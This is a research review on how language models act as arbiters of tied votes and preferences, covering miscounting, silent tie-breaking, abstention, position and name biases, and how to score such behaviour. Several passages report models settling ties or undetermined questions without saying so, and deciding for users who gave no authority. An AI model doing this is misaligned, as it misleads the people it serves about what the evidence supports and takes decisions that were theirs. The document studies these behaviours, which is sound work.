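A model that names a winner in a tied vote may have miscounted. Miscounting can't explain the top-k results, since the brackets showed the ties and there were no votes to add up. Hosseini and colleagues tested counting separately by asking how many people in a group prefer one item to another. The groups had 50 people ranking 50 items, or 100 people ranking 100.

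| Model | Correct count, 50 people, no ties | 50 people, with ties | 100 people, no ties | 100 people, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 70% | 57% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 30% | 13% | 10% |
| OSS-120B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In groups of 50 with ties, the wrong answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini were off by about one person on average, Claude's by 2.7 and OSS-120B's by 9.6. Hosseini and colleagues treat OSS-120B's total failure as peculiar to that model. An error of one person is enough to hide a tie. If 20 people want the dishwasher, 20 want the sofa and ten are indifferent, miscounting the sofa's supporters as 21 makes the sofa the winner.

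Indifferent voters also give an arbiter more to count. When everyone takes a side, it can count one side and subtract from the total, but when some people are indifferent, it has to count both sides. If errors in the two counts were independent, GPT-5.2's 80% accuracy would give it a 64% chance of getting both right, and Claude's 30% would give it a 9% chance. The errors may well be correlated, so these figures are only rough.

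Models that counted well did not always keep ties. Gemini was the second-best counter in groups of 50 but never kept a tied group whole, while Claude counted much worse and kept half of them whole. In the vote tied at 20 each, a model that answered "sofa 21, dishwasher 20" would have miscounted, while one that answered "20 each, so get the sofa" would have counted correctly and then broken the tie.

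These counts are much harder than adding up the housemates' ten votes, since 50 people ranking 50 items produce 2,500 entries.

Short ballots caused a different problem. When people could leave items off their lists, accuracy in groups of 50 fell to 40% for GPT-5.2, 30% for Claude and 10% for Gemini. Most of the wrong answers from GPT-5.2 and Gemini (83% and 89%) matched the total you get if you assume that anyone who listed the first item but not the second prefers the first. Hosseini and colleagues call this assumption unwarranted, which seems a little harsh, since ranked-choice elections effectively place an omitted candidate below every ranked one. But the prompt didn't include that rule, and an omission can also mean that someone has no opinion.

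### Assumptions that go unsaid

In their main results, Hosseini and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it said that the question had no determined answer, so a reply that gave an answer and named the assumption behind it got no credit. They therefore rechecked the bundle questions, where neither bundle was better item by item, to see how many replies at least named the rule they had used.

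| Model | Said it couldn't be decided | Chose a bundle and stated the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3% | 17% |
| OSS-120B | 0% | 0% |

Even on the more generous scoring, no model gets above 23%. In 70% to 100% of its replies, each model picked the bundle with the best single item without explaining why that item should decide the choice.

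In the versions with tied or incomplete rankings, the models returned "Can't decide" at most 20% of the time, even though the prompt told them to do so if there was no preference. Replacing the symbols with words made little difference. Hosseini and colleagues described someone who likes pizza most, then sushi, and so on, and asked which of two meals the person would prefer. GPT-5.2 never said that the answer was undetermined in 60 tries, and OSS-120B said so about once. Claude and OSS-120B still never abstained when the researchers set the randomness in their word choice to zero, so randomness doesn't explain why they always picked an answer.

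When the models could write and run code, they stopped making errors caused by the size of the input on questions with a definite answer. Their answers to the undetermined bundle and ranking questions were still all wrong, because they wrote their assumptions into the program.

The same thing could easily happen with a vote. In Python, the usual one-line way to find the option with the most votes returns the first tied option it finds. An assistant that used this line would count ten ballots correctly and break the tie without any sign that one existed. To detect the tie, it would have to write a separate check for equal totals. Hosseini and colleagues found that models often wrote such checks when they had to search for an allocation that might not exist, but wrote none for the undetermined preference questions. Adding worked examples to the prompt, or telling the models not to make assumptions,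 didn't reliably help.

### The effect of an "unknown" option

A simpler remedy is to include "there is no answer" among the permitted answers. Hosseini and colleagues tested this with incomplete sets of comparisons. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, it follows that they prefer a to c, but if no chain of comparisons connects two items, the preference between them can't be inferred. The models saw 150 comparisons among 100 items and had to say which of two items the person preferred. In some questions, a chain of length nine connected the two items, and in others no chain did. The multiple-choice version added the option that there was not enough information to decide.

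| Model | Correct on unanswerable questions, open → with option | Correct on answerable questions, open → with option |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% → 100% | 100% → 33% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% → 100% | 17% → 10% |
| OSS-120B | 100% → 100% | 23% → 10% |

For Claude, the "not enough information" option mostly replaced one error with another, though a tester who used only unanswerable questions would conclude that it had fixed everything. Claude's average over the two kinds of question rose from 50% to about 67%, but always choosing the option would give 50%. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B ended up close to that 50%, at 55%. Only Gemini used the option when it applied and ignored it when it didn't, which is odd because Gemini never chose "uncertain" in the top-k task.

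In a test with votes, the matching error is the false tie, where an arbiter announces a tie although one side has won. The false-tie rate is the share of votes with a winner that the arbiter calls a tie. Claude's fall from 100% to 33% is a good reason to measure this rate, but it probably doesn't predict the rate well for a small vote, because the chains in that test were long. When the chain had length three, GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B answered every question correctly without the option. Hosseini and colleagues also found no comparable drop in accuracy on questions about complete rankings, where models almost always committed to an answer. The risk of a false tie seems greatest when an answer exists but takes a lot of work to find.

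In another of their tasks, ten people each own a house and may swap. The model has to find an allocation that no group could improve on by trading among themselves, where an improvement leaves at least one member better off and none worse off. When people rank some houses equal, there may be no such allocation. On 30 of these impossible cases, GPT-5.2 said that no solution existed 24 times when the prompt included a sentence saying it could return an empty answer, and never when that sentence was left out. Its arguments for impossibility were correct, so it could work out that there was no solution but did not report this without the added sentence. With 30 people instead of ten, it never reported impossibility under either prompt.

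When the models instead chose from a menu of ready-made allocations, none of them picked "none of the above" if the menu contained a correct allocation. This may be because checking a few finished proposals is easier than building one. When the menu contained no correct allocation, GPT-5.2, Gemini and OSS-120B picked "none of the above" 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude only 3%.

### When the users keep the decision

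Du's study of two users whose ratings supported different options also varied who had permission to decide. In one case, the ratings out of ten were:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Option C has the highest total, but the first user gives it only 1. Option D has a lower total and suits both users moderately well. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus nearly always named a single option when nobody had said who should decide whether to use the total or the lower of the two ratings.

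In a second condition, the users told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. In at least 99.9% of replies, the models explained which approach led to which option and asked the users to choose. These replies are very close to a good report of a tie, although the prompt had more or less described this response in advance. In a third condition, the users let the model pick a reasonable method and asked for a brief explanation. All three models named an option every time.

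The restraint in the second condition wasn't a general refusal to recommend. When Du gave the same instruction for pairs of users who had the same favourite, GPT recommended an option to every pair, Claude to 98.5% and Qwen to only 82.8%.

Results were less clear when the two users had different favourites but both rules selected the same option. GPT named an option in 1.0% of these cases, Qwen in 20.3% and Claude in 65.3%. Du says that other rules are also worth considering, and a third reasonable rule might have chosen a different option, so these cases have no agreed error rate. If the two rules were the only ones worth considering, GPT would seem to have named an option too rarely.

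When the models were allowed to pick the method, they differed in which option they recommended. With the randomly generated ratings, GPT recommended the option with the highest total in 79% of these cases, Qwen in 81% and Claude in 53%. In the example above, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. The invitation to pick a method also changed GPT's recommendations, since GPT had chosen the option with the highest total in 95.5% of cases when nobody mentioned authority.

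Something similar is likely in a tied vote. An assistant told to "just pick one" will probably pick, and one told to check with the group before settling any conflict will probably check. A housemate who types only "What should we do?" has given neither instruction, and in Du's experiment, models given neither instruction usually decided for the users without asking.

### Coin flips, "depends" and "equal"

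Some choices have no right answer, and people often decline to make them. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine language models with people on a choice between two patients who both need the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. In nine of the 14 scenarios they differed in only one of these, and the other five required a trade-off. Respondents could choose either patient or flip a coin.

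People chose to flip a coin fairly evenly across the scenarios, while the models did so in very few. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still much less than people did. Dickerson and colleagues then replaced "flip a coin" with other options that avoided choosing one patient: both patients deserve the kidney, neither does, they are too similar, or "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models still rarely took any of these options.

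In a given scenario, a model tended to flip the coin either every time or never. When the models saw each case without the earlier conversation, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always flipped the coin in one scenario where the patients differed only in drinking, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in two.

A firm answer isn't an error in this study, because no two patients were identical and no set of votes determined the result. The study compares the models' answers with those of people, who may flip a coin because they find the claims equal or because they want to avoid responsibility. The models are also old by now, and the newest is Gemini 2.5 Pro.

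Further training can make a model choose a coin flip more often. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Before this training, none of the models ever chose to flip a coin, but afterwards all four did in a substantial share of cases. However, more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they didn't flip in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Some of these mismatches were unavoidable because people disagreed about similar patients. A simple decision tree trained on the same data predicted 64% of the decisions, compared with 66% for the best of the four language models.

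Models gave neutral answers far more often when *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 of them about their own priorities. Each question compared two of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and models could choose either value, "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% to 100% across models. Qwen-3-8B mostly answered "Depends", while Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" about 70% of the time. In concrete dilemmas involving these values, the versions of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers nearly every time.

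There is some evidence that these neutral answers carry information and aren't just a polite way of avoiding the question. Mahajan and colleagues ranked each model's values using only the comparisons where it took a side, then compared this ranking with one based on its choices in dilemmas where it had to pick. For Llama-3.1-405B, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 when the model had to take a side in every abstract comparison to about 0.7 when it could opt out. Opting out seems to have filtered out the weak preferences. When the models could opt out of the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many of them, since they left so few choices to rank.

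"Depends" would be a poor answer to the housemates' five–five vote, which is tied regardless of the circumstances. It suits a question like whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, where the answer can change with the situation. "Equal" fits the vote better, but a model that readily calls two of its own values equal may still not say that two purchases have equal support.

### One model, the same pairs, 60% ties or 4%

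Researchers often use language models to judge other models' answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 to judge 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal for 59.8% of the pairs. When it saw both answers together and could reply A, B or TIE, it replied TIE for only 3.9% of the same pairs.

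Separate scoring produced so many ties mainly because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. Many of those ties were artificial. On 3,662 pairs, the separate scores were tied but a reference score supplied with the data favoured one answer. In the side-by-side comparison, GPT-5 named a winner for 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its verdicts matched the reference, so fewer ties meant better judgements overall.

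GPT-5, the judge, may also have reported too few ties when it compared answers side by side. Landesberg's totals imply that about 520 pairs had both equal separate scores and equal reference scores. Only about 200 of the judge's side-by-side ties could have been among those pairs, so it called fewer than 40% of them ties. Equal reference scores don't prove that two answers are equally good, but they are the best evidence of a true tie in this study.

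An election count is exact. If two candidates have five votes each, a model can't find a slight lead by looking harder, as GPT-5 apparently could with two similar answers. A habit of always finding a winner would therefore be less useful in a vote than it was in comparing answers.

### Why the rates differ

The form of the answer clearly affects how often models report ties, because changing it changed the rate for the same model and material. The strongest examples are GPT-5 on the paired answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the incomplete comparisons and GPT-5.2 on the house swaps. A rate of reported ties means little without the exact wording of the question and the permitted replies.

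The studies also differ in whether a neutral answer was correct. It was correct for Hosseini and colleagues' undetermined questions, optional in the kidney study, debatable for questions about the models' own values, and often wrong in the judge study. A model that reported every real tie and no false ones could therefore have a very high rate of neutral answers in one study and a low rate in another.

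The tasks also differ in how much the model has to work out. The top-k task marked ties with brackets, while the incomplete comparisons required a search through 150 statements. An ordinary tied vote falls somewhere between the two.

It is harder to say why models so often commit to an answer when they could have said there wasn't one. Hosseini and colleagues attribute this to training on questions that always have a solution. This is plausible, but their experiments can't test it because they compare finished models. Another possibility is that models give an answer to be helpful, since people who ask for a recommendation usually want one. Du's results fit that explanation quite well, as the same models stopped recommending as soon as users asked them to.

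Differences between models are hard to separate from these other factors, because few models appear in more than one study. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception, and its behavior varied. It seldom chose a coin flip when allocating kidneys and never answered "uncertain" about a top-k list, but it used the "not enough information" option perfectly.

There is even less evidence about the newest models. Du's three models are the most recent in these studies, but they were not tested on tied profiles. Hosseini and colleagues obtained the top-k and counting results from older models. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Newer systems will probably miscount less, especially if they can run code, but the code experiment gives reason to doubt that this alone would make them report ties. The models in that experiment calculated correctly and still answered every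 undetermined question as if it had an answer.

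## Hidden tie-breakers: order, labels, names and framing

When an assistant counts a five–five vote correctly but still answers "the dishwasher", it may be responding to a cue unrelated to either purchase, such as the dishwasher's place at the top of the list or the letter A beside it. Evidence about such cues comes mostly from choices between investments, paint colours, job candidates and written answers, so applying it to a tied vote takes some inference.

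### How a small pull decides a close case

Let d be the strength with which everything else in the prompt pulls the assistant towards the dishwasher, and let b be the pull of first place in the list. In a standard model of choice, the probability that the assistant names the dishwasher is

σ(d + b) if the dishwasher comes first, and σ(d − b) if it comes second,

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a pull into a probability. Let b = 1. If the votes pull hard, say d = 4, the assistant names the dishwasher 99% of the time from first place and 95% from second, so the order hardly shows. If nothing else favours either purchase, d = 0, and the figures become 73% and 27%.

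In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) found this pattern in investment choices. They asked seven open-weight models, whose internal scores researchers can read directly, to choose between two portfolios labelled A and B, each with an expected return and risk level. They posed each question twice, swapping the portfolios between the labels, and counted how often a model chose the same label both times.

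| Pair of portfolios | Same slot picked both times |
|---|---|
| One has a higher return and lower risk | 0 of 1,260 pairs |
| One has a higher return but also higher risk | 14.0% |
| The two are equally good on the model's own estimated preferences | 42.0% |

In the last row, the rate ranged from 26.7% for Gemma 2 to 58.9% for the larger Llama 3.1 model.

They also offered identical portfolios, this time to twelve models. GPT-4o gave its favoured label more than 99% of the probability on average, and Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave theirs practically all of it. The smaller Llama 3.1 model gave its favoured label only about 58%. Llama also responded least to real differences in return and risk. Gemma 4 responded most to those differences, yet it always favoured one label when there were none. A more decisive model therefore isn't necessarily a safer arbiter in a tie.

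Buchanan and Foster found that position decided 14% of the choices between portfolios that differed in return and risk. This contradicts their main text, which says that position matters only when the portfolios are identical and that the bias is therefore harmless. Even if the bias appeared only in ties, it would do harm in a tied vote, because five housemates want a different purchase from the one they get.

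All these models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. When Buchanan and Foster let four small models explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias mostly grew. By their estimates, the smaller Llama 3.1 model would pick the first of two equally attractive portfolios about 54% of the time without reasoning and 93% of the time with it. Qwen 3 8B switched from favouring the first portfolio to favouring the second.

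### Place in the list or letter A?

Option A always came first in those prompts, so the same-slot counts can't show whether the models favoured first place or the letter. A tester can separate them by sometimes putting B at the top. Each kind of bias then gives a different pattern of answers to the same five–five vote:

| Layout of the two options | Assistant that follows first place | Assistant that follows letter A | Assistant that favours the word "dishwasher" |
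|---|---|---|---|
| A. dishwasher, B. sofa | dishwasher | dishwasher | dishwasher |
| A. sofa, B. dishwasher | sofa | sofa | dishwasher |
| B. dishwasher, A. sofa | dishwasher | sofa | dishwasher |
| B. sofa, A. dishwasher | sofa | dishwasher | dishwasher |

*Unveiling Selection Biases* (2024) used the same logic for multiple-choice questions, with separate tests for changing the option symbols, the order, or both.

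More recent results suggest that an option's position usually matters more than its label. Buchanan and Foster replaced A and B with randomly chosen labels and found no meaningful difference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options, changing only the labels, from a and b to x and y. At some time horizons, most models gave nearly the same answers under both sets of labels. At others, several model families were less stable, and order bias was also strong at those horizons. Because x still comes before y in the alphabet, this test would not detect a model that favours the earlier letter.

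A bias towards a position or a label violates neutrality, as the alphabetical clause did. The assistant's choice depends on the order of the list, which is neither a vote nor a fact about the purchase. This violates neutrality even though the assistant isn't biased against sofas in particular and would choose the sofa if somebody moved it to the top.

### Good options first, poor options last

The position a model favours can depend on the options. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose the stronger of two job candidates or the better of two wall colours for a child's room. They sorted the options into four quality tiers and presented pairs from the same tier in both orders. They also varied the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. At temperature 0, a model gives almost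 the same answer every time.

The table shows how often each model chose the first of two colours at temperature 1, where answers vary more. It includes a later run with a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Model | Ideal colours | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

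Each figure comes from 100 comparisons, and only Llama's 60% could easily be due to chance. All four models favoured the first colour when both were good and the second when both were poor, though they switched at different points. The résumés showed the same pattern, and the three smaller models almost always chose the second of the weakest candidates.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with an implicit baseline from its training, so that the first option gains if it is above the baseline and loses if it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain their results with three options. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three plain colours, while Llama 3 8B, given three fair colours, chose the first and the last equally often and never the middle one.

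If tied votes follow the same pattern, a household split between two treats would tend to get the first on the list, and a household split between two unpleasant chores would tend to get the second. A tester who used only treats would wrongly describe the bias as favoring whatever is listed first, and averaging over treats and chores might hide the bias. For a three-way tie, reversing the list leaves the middle option in the middle, so the tester has to put each option in each position.

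#### Robust, fragile and indifferent

Order might matter only when a model has no preference, or it might override a preference that the model does have. Yin and colleagues distinguish these cases by showing each pair equally often in both orders, first at temperature 0 and then at temperature 1:

- A preference for a over b is **robust** if the model chooses a in both orders at temperature 0, and more than half the time at temperature 1.
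- It is **fragile** if position decides at temperature 0, so that each option wins half the time, but the model chooses a more than half the time at temperature 1.
- The model is **indifferent** if each option wins half the time at both temperatures.

Their numerical example shows how a fragile preference can stay hidden. A model values a at 5 and b at 5.1, and being first adds 0.2. At temperature 0, a wins by 5.2 to 5.1 when it is first, and b wins by 5.3 to 5 when it is first, so the model looks indifferent although it values b more. If random noise between −0.4 and 0.4 is added to the first option's value, a wins 62.5% of the time when it is first, and b wins 87.5% of the time when it is first. Over both orders, b wins 62.5% of the comparisons, which reveals the preference.

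At temperature 0, position decided at least 98% of the answers for all twelve combinations of model and colour tier. Yin and colleagues then ran 600 comparisons per pair at temperature 1. The models had a statistically significant preference for one colour in eight of the twelve colour pairs, and for one résumé in five of the twelve résumé pairs. A few of these results could be due to chance, but five of the colour results and four of the résumé results remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

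With plain colours, Claude 3 Haiku chose Pale Linen over Oyster 64% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it chose whichever colour came second, so it chose Oyster when Pale Linen was listed first, even though it had chosen Oyster less often at temperature 1. Llama 3 8B showed the same pattern with harsh colours, where it chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time.

These choices are worse only by the model's own standard, since nobody established that Oyster is a bad colour for a bedroom. The results show that order sometimes overrides a preference, and that a model which always picks the option in the same position isn't necessarily indifferent. They can't show how common fragile preferences are in general, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither option always won.

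### Names, of options and of voters

The job candidates in that study had invented names, and some names won more often than others. Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 direct comparisons. When it chose among three candidates, each of 30 names would have won 32 times without bias, but the totals ranged from 8 to 62. All the names were common among white Americans. Yin and colleagues checked that the effect followed the name by swapping names while keeping the other personal details fixed. GPT-4o-mini showed almost no such bias when choosing among three. In all three models, position had a stronger effect than gender, and it mostly had a stronger effect than names.

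In that task the names belonged to the options, so favouring one name violated neutrality. A household could have the same problem if two plumbers each had five votes and the assistant chose one because of how the firm's name sounded.

A voter's name can also break a tie. An assistant that favoured Ruth's choice because it was hers would violate anonymity, just as her casting vote did. So would an assistant that favoured the choice of whichever housemate typed the question.

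The order of the ballots also matters for anonymity. Suppose the five dishwasher supporters post in the chat first and the five sofa supporters reply. If the assistant chooses the dishwasher, but chooses the sofa when the same ten messages arrive in reverse order, the result depends on who spoke when. Yin and colleagues mention that some models favour certain parts of their input regardless of content, because of the way they process long text. They didn't study this tendency, but it could produce such a result.

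Voter order and option order are easy to mix up. In a pasted chat with no separate list of options, the first ballot also introduces the first option, so reversing the messages changes both orders. To isolate voter order, a tester can name the options in a fixed sentence above the ballots and shuffle only the ballots.

### Framing the question

A yes-or-no question can favour one option even without a list. Suppose a housemate asks, "Should we get the dishwasher instead of the sofa?" An assistant that tends to say yes would choose the dishwasher, but would switch to the sofa if the housemate asked, "Should we get the sofa instead of the dishwasher?" An assistant that tends to say no would make the opposite choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like the first assistant in Hosseini and colleagues' test of tied rankings, where it said yes whichever tied item the question named.

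Wording can also make one option look like an action and the other like leaving things alone. If someone writes, "The sofa is in our basket. Should we change it to the dishwasher?", a cautious assistant may keep the sofa, but it would keep the dishwasher if that were in the basket instead.

Habits like these violate neutrality if the difference exists only in the wording. But a deposit already paid on the sofa would be a real difference. An assistant with an undisclosed preference for inaction would in effect apply a status-quo rule that the group hadn't agreed to, and whoever phrased the question would decide which option counted as inaction.

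Small changes in wording can alter how strongly position matters. Buchanan and Foster repeated their identical-portfolio test with two other versions of the instructions. Gemma 2 gave its favoured label 60% of the probability in the original version and 91% in one that replaced "options" with "portfolios" and "choose" with "select". Ministral 3's figure fell from 96% to 64% when the prompt became a compact list. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* varied the scenario around its choices in eight ways. Some models' preference for the long-term option moved by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed. None of these tests used tied votes, but their results are a good reason not to rely on a single wording.

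### Is always picking A a sign of indifference?

*Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences implied by models' choices, interprets order effects more favourably. It treats always picking A, or always picking B, as a strategy models have learned for expressing indifference when a prompt forces them to choose.

In its clearest example, GPT-4o was asked whether it would prefer $3,000 or a car. The model answered A whichever option came first, so it took the money in one order and the car in the other. It made sensible choices at the other two amounts, taking the money in both orders when the offer was $10,000 and the car in both when it was $1,000. Order therefore changed the choice only at the middle amount.

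*Utility Engineering* also fitted a model of preferences to many such choices and tested it on choices left out of the fitting. Counting a choice of the same slot in both orders as a 50–50 split improved the predictions for a wide range of language models. Order effects were rarer in larger models, which had more definite preferences. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) found that order bias persisted in three models but was weaker than in smaller models.

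This evidence shows that order effects don't necessarily make a model's preferences meaningless, but it doesn't establish that the model is indifferent whenever it picks the same slot in both orders. If first place adds a fixed boost, GPT-4o will answer A in both orders whenever it is indifferent or its preference is weaker than the boost. It might have slightly preferred the car to $3,000 and still answered A both times. Treating such cases as 50–50 would improve predictions whether or not the model is indifferent, because it cancels the boost.

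Yin and colleagues' results for Pale Linen and Hot Pink favour the explanation with a boost, as do the 14% of unequal portfolio pairs in Buchanan and Foster's count. A model that picks one colour 56% of the time is arguably close enough to indifferent for practical purposes, so the indifference reading seems fair for many of the colour results, but less so for the preferences of 64% and 65%.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *BayesJudge* that if a judge can answer only A or B, its answers can't show how often it sees a tie. If the answers split 60–40, the judge might never see a tie, or it might see one in 90% of cases and split those 60–40 too. The paper recommends letting the judge answer "tie".

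When a vote is tied, a housemate who gets the answer "A" can't tell whether the AI is indifferent or firmly recommends A without asking again with the options in the other order.

### Averaging over both orders

Researchers commonly deal with order bias by asking each question in both orders and averaging the answers. In a symmetric tie where only order affects the answer, the average is exactly one half, because σ(b) + σ(−b) = 1 for any b. If the assistant names the dishwasher 98% of the time when it is listed first and 2% when it is listed second, the average is 50%.

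Each household sees the result of only one order. If it lists the dishwasher first, it has a 98% chance of being told to buy the dishwasher, even though the dishwasher and the sofa each win 50% of the time when averaged over both orders. Whoever writes the list therefore largely decides the tie, perhaps without knowing it. As with the landlords and tenants, the advantage also doesn't cancel out across users if the same side is usually listed first.

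Shuffling the options would help in a tie, as it would on the landlords' form. Yin and colleagues object that randomising the order only randomises which option benefits from the bias. That is a serious objection when one option is better, but when two options have equal support, randomising which one benefits is a fair lottery. Shuffling wouldn't remove a bias towards a name, because the name moves with the option.

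Averaging can also hide a real preference. Suppose an assistant moderately prefers the dishwasher, with d = 0.5, and would choose it 62% of the time if position had no effect. With a strong bias of b = 4 towards the first position, it chooses the dishwasher 98.9% of the time when it is listed first and 2.9% when it is listed second. The average is 50.9%, which a tester with 600 answers couldn't distinguish from 50%. Yin and colleagues' definition of indifference has the same problem. For several résumé tiers, position decided nearly every answer even at temperature 1, so an even split between résumés in those tiers may hide a preference.

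If the tester can see the probabilities behind the answers, it is better to average their log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of choosing the dishwasher divided by the chance of choosing the sofa. In the example, the log-odds are 4.5 in one order and −3.5 in the other, so

(4.5 + (−3.5)) / 2 = 0.5,

which recovers the preference. Half the difference, (4.5 − (−3.5)) / 2 = 4, recovers the pull of first place. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this result, and Buchanan and Foster use the same correction. It assumes that first place has the same pull in both orders. In Buchanan and Foster's data the pull also varied with the portfolios, and for Qwen 3 8B its average changed sign when they drew the pairs at random, so an estimate from one set of questions may not apply to another.

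Combining whole verdicts can create ties. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) studied models that pick the better of two answers, with each answer placed first in half the votes. To illustrate the effect they describe, suppose two judges each vote four times, twice in each order, and both are right 60% of the time on average. One ignores position, while the other is always right when the correct answer comes first but right only 20% of the time when it comes second.

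| Outcome of four votes | Judge that ignores position | Judge that depends on position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins | 47.5% | 36% |
| Tie, two votes each | 34.6% | 64% |
| Wrong answer wins | 17.9% | 0% |

The position-dependent judge produces nearly twice as many ties as the other judge, although both favour the correct answer by the same amount. It looks less accurate if a tie counts as no answer, but slightly more accurate if a coin toss settles the ties, with 68% correct against 64.8%.

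Feng and colleagues found that lowering the temperature of Qwen3.6-27B produced more two–two ties, and that switching from abstention to a coin toss changed the estimated effect on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. In one comparison of why judges disagree with themselves, randomness between calls accounted for 76.3% of the disagreement for Qwen and 88.5% for GPT-OSS, while the order of the answers was the largest source for Gemma 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A model like the last two could look consistent when asked the same question repeatedly with the answers in the same order, even if it is mostly following that order.

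### Ballot papers

Election officials have long dealt with order effects among human voters. A candidate at the top of a ballot paper often gains a small advantage, especially when voters know little about the candidates. In Australia, a vote that numbers the candidates straight down the page is called a donkey vote. Tasmania prints its ballot papers in several orders so that no candidate is always at the top.

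Early work with language models found the same sensitivity. *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) reversed the answer choices in survey questions that a GPT model had answered almost uniformly. A third of those answers were not robust to the change, and one shift was much larger than order effects usually are in people. *LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 as voters with data from a human voting experiment, and found that the order of presentation influenced the outcome. Much newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so both studies are now mainly of historical interest.

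Rotating the order of candidates across ballot papers works because an election has many voters. If 2% of them number the candidates straight down the page, and two candidates are each listed first on half the papers, each gains about one percentage point and the advantage nearly cancels. An AI arbiter reads one list and gives one answer for the whole group, so randomizing the order doesn't cancel its order bias within that decision.

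## Building and scoring the test

A benchmark can reveal a silent tie-break only if it includes tied cases and scores how the system handles them. Existing benchmarks mostly accept any of the tied options, leave ties out, or settle them in advance. These choices make sense for what those benchmarks measure, but they don't work for a test of arbiters.

### How existing benchmarks handle ties

Suppose the dishwasher and the sofa tie and the freezer loses. A tester can compare an answer with the correct set of winners in at least three ways.

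| Answer | Exact match | Subset of the winners | Any overlap with the winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | wrong | right | right |
| Dishwasher and sofa | right | right | right |
| Dishwasher, sofa and freezer | wrong | wrong | right |

Waterschoot and colleagues scored answers by overlap, which hides silent tie-breaks and rewards padding, since an answer listing every item would always be right. To check for padding, they compared the lengths of the lists. The correct lists averaged 2.87 items. Mistral's averaged 3.80, which may have inflated its accuracy, and the other three models' averaged between 1.56 and 2.36. Silent tie-breaking would produce short lists like these, but miscounting could too.

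*Learning How to Vote with Principles* (Hornischer and Terzopoulou, 2024) defines both exact-match and subset accuracy for small neural networks trained to imitate voting rules. An arbiter that picks one of the winners in every tie without declaring the tie gets full marks on subset accuracy but fails every tied profile on exact match, so it helps to report both.

Du kept only profiles with a unique winner under each of the two rules. When two people rate five options at random from 0 to 10, about 17% of profiles tie under the rule that compares lowest ratings. Keeping only unique winners must therefore have removed many ties, along with any evidence of how the models handle them.

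*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* includes a priority order for breaking ties in every prompt, so a model that follows that order is only obeying an instruction.

Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, had to break ties among language models. They asked 25 models to forecast real events and combined the answers from groups of them. On one benchmark, the share of decisions with tied answers rose from 22.3% on yes-or-no questions to 80.6% on the hardest questions, which asked for ordered lists. The main results broke ties alphabetically, and an appendix compared this with choosing at random. The expected score of a random choice is just the average score of the tied answers:

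E[score] = (1/|T|) Σ s(c), summed over the answers c in the tied set T.

If one of two tied forecasts is right and the other is wrong, the question scores half a point. Compared with this baseline, breaking ties alphabetically lowered the score by 0.022 points on average, and breaking them in reverse alphabetical order raised it by 0.010. The difference of 0.033 between the two orders is larger than the gap between the best small group of models and all 25 voting together (0.302 against 0.296). None of the fixed rules did reliably better than chance.

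The random baseline works well in forecasting because it keeps an arbitrary convention from influencing the score. In a household vote, however, neither tied option is correct, and averaging over them would hide which one the assistant names. Chetlapalli and colleagues also counted abstentions as misses, so that a group of models couldn't raise its score by skipping hard questions. In a test of arbiters, that rule would penalise a correct report of a tie.

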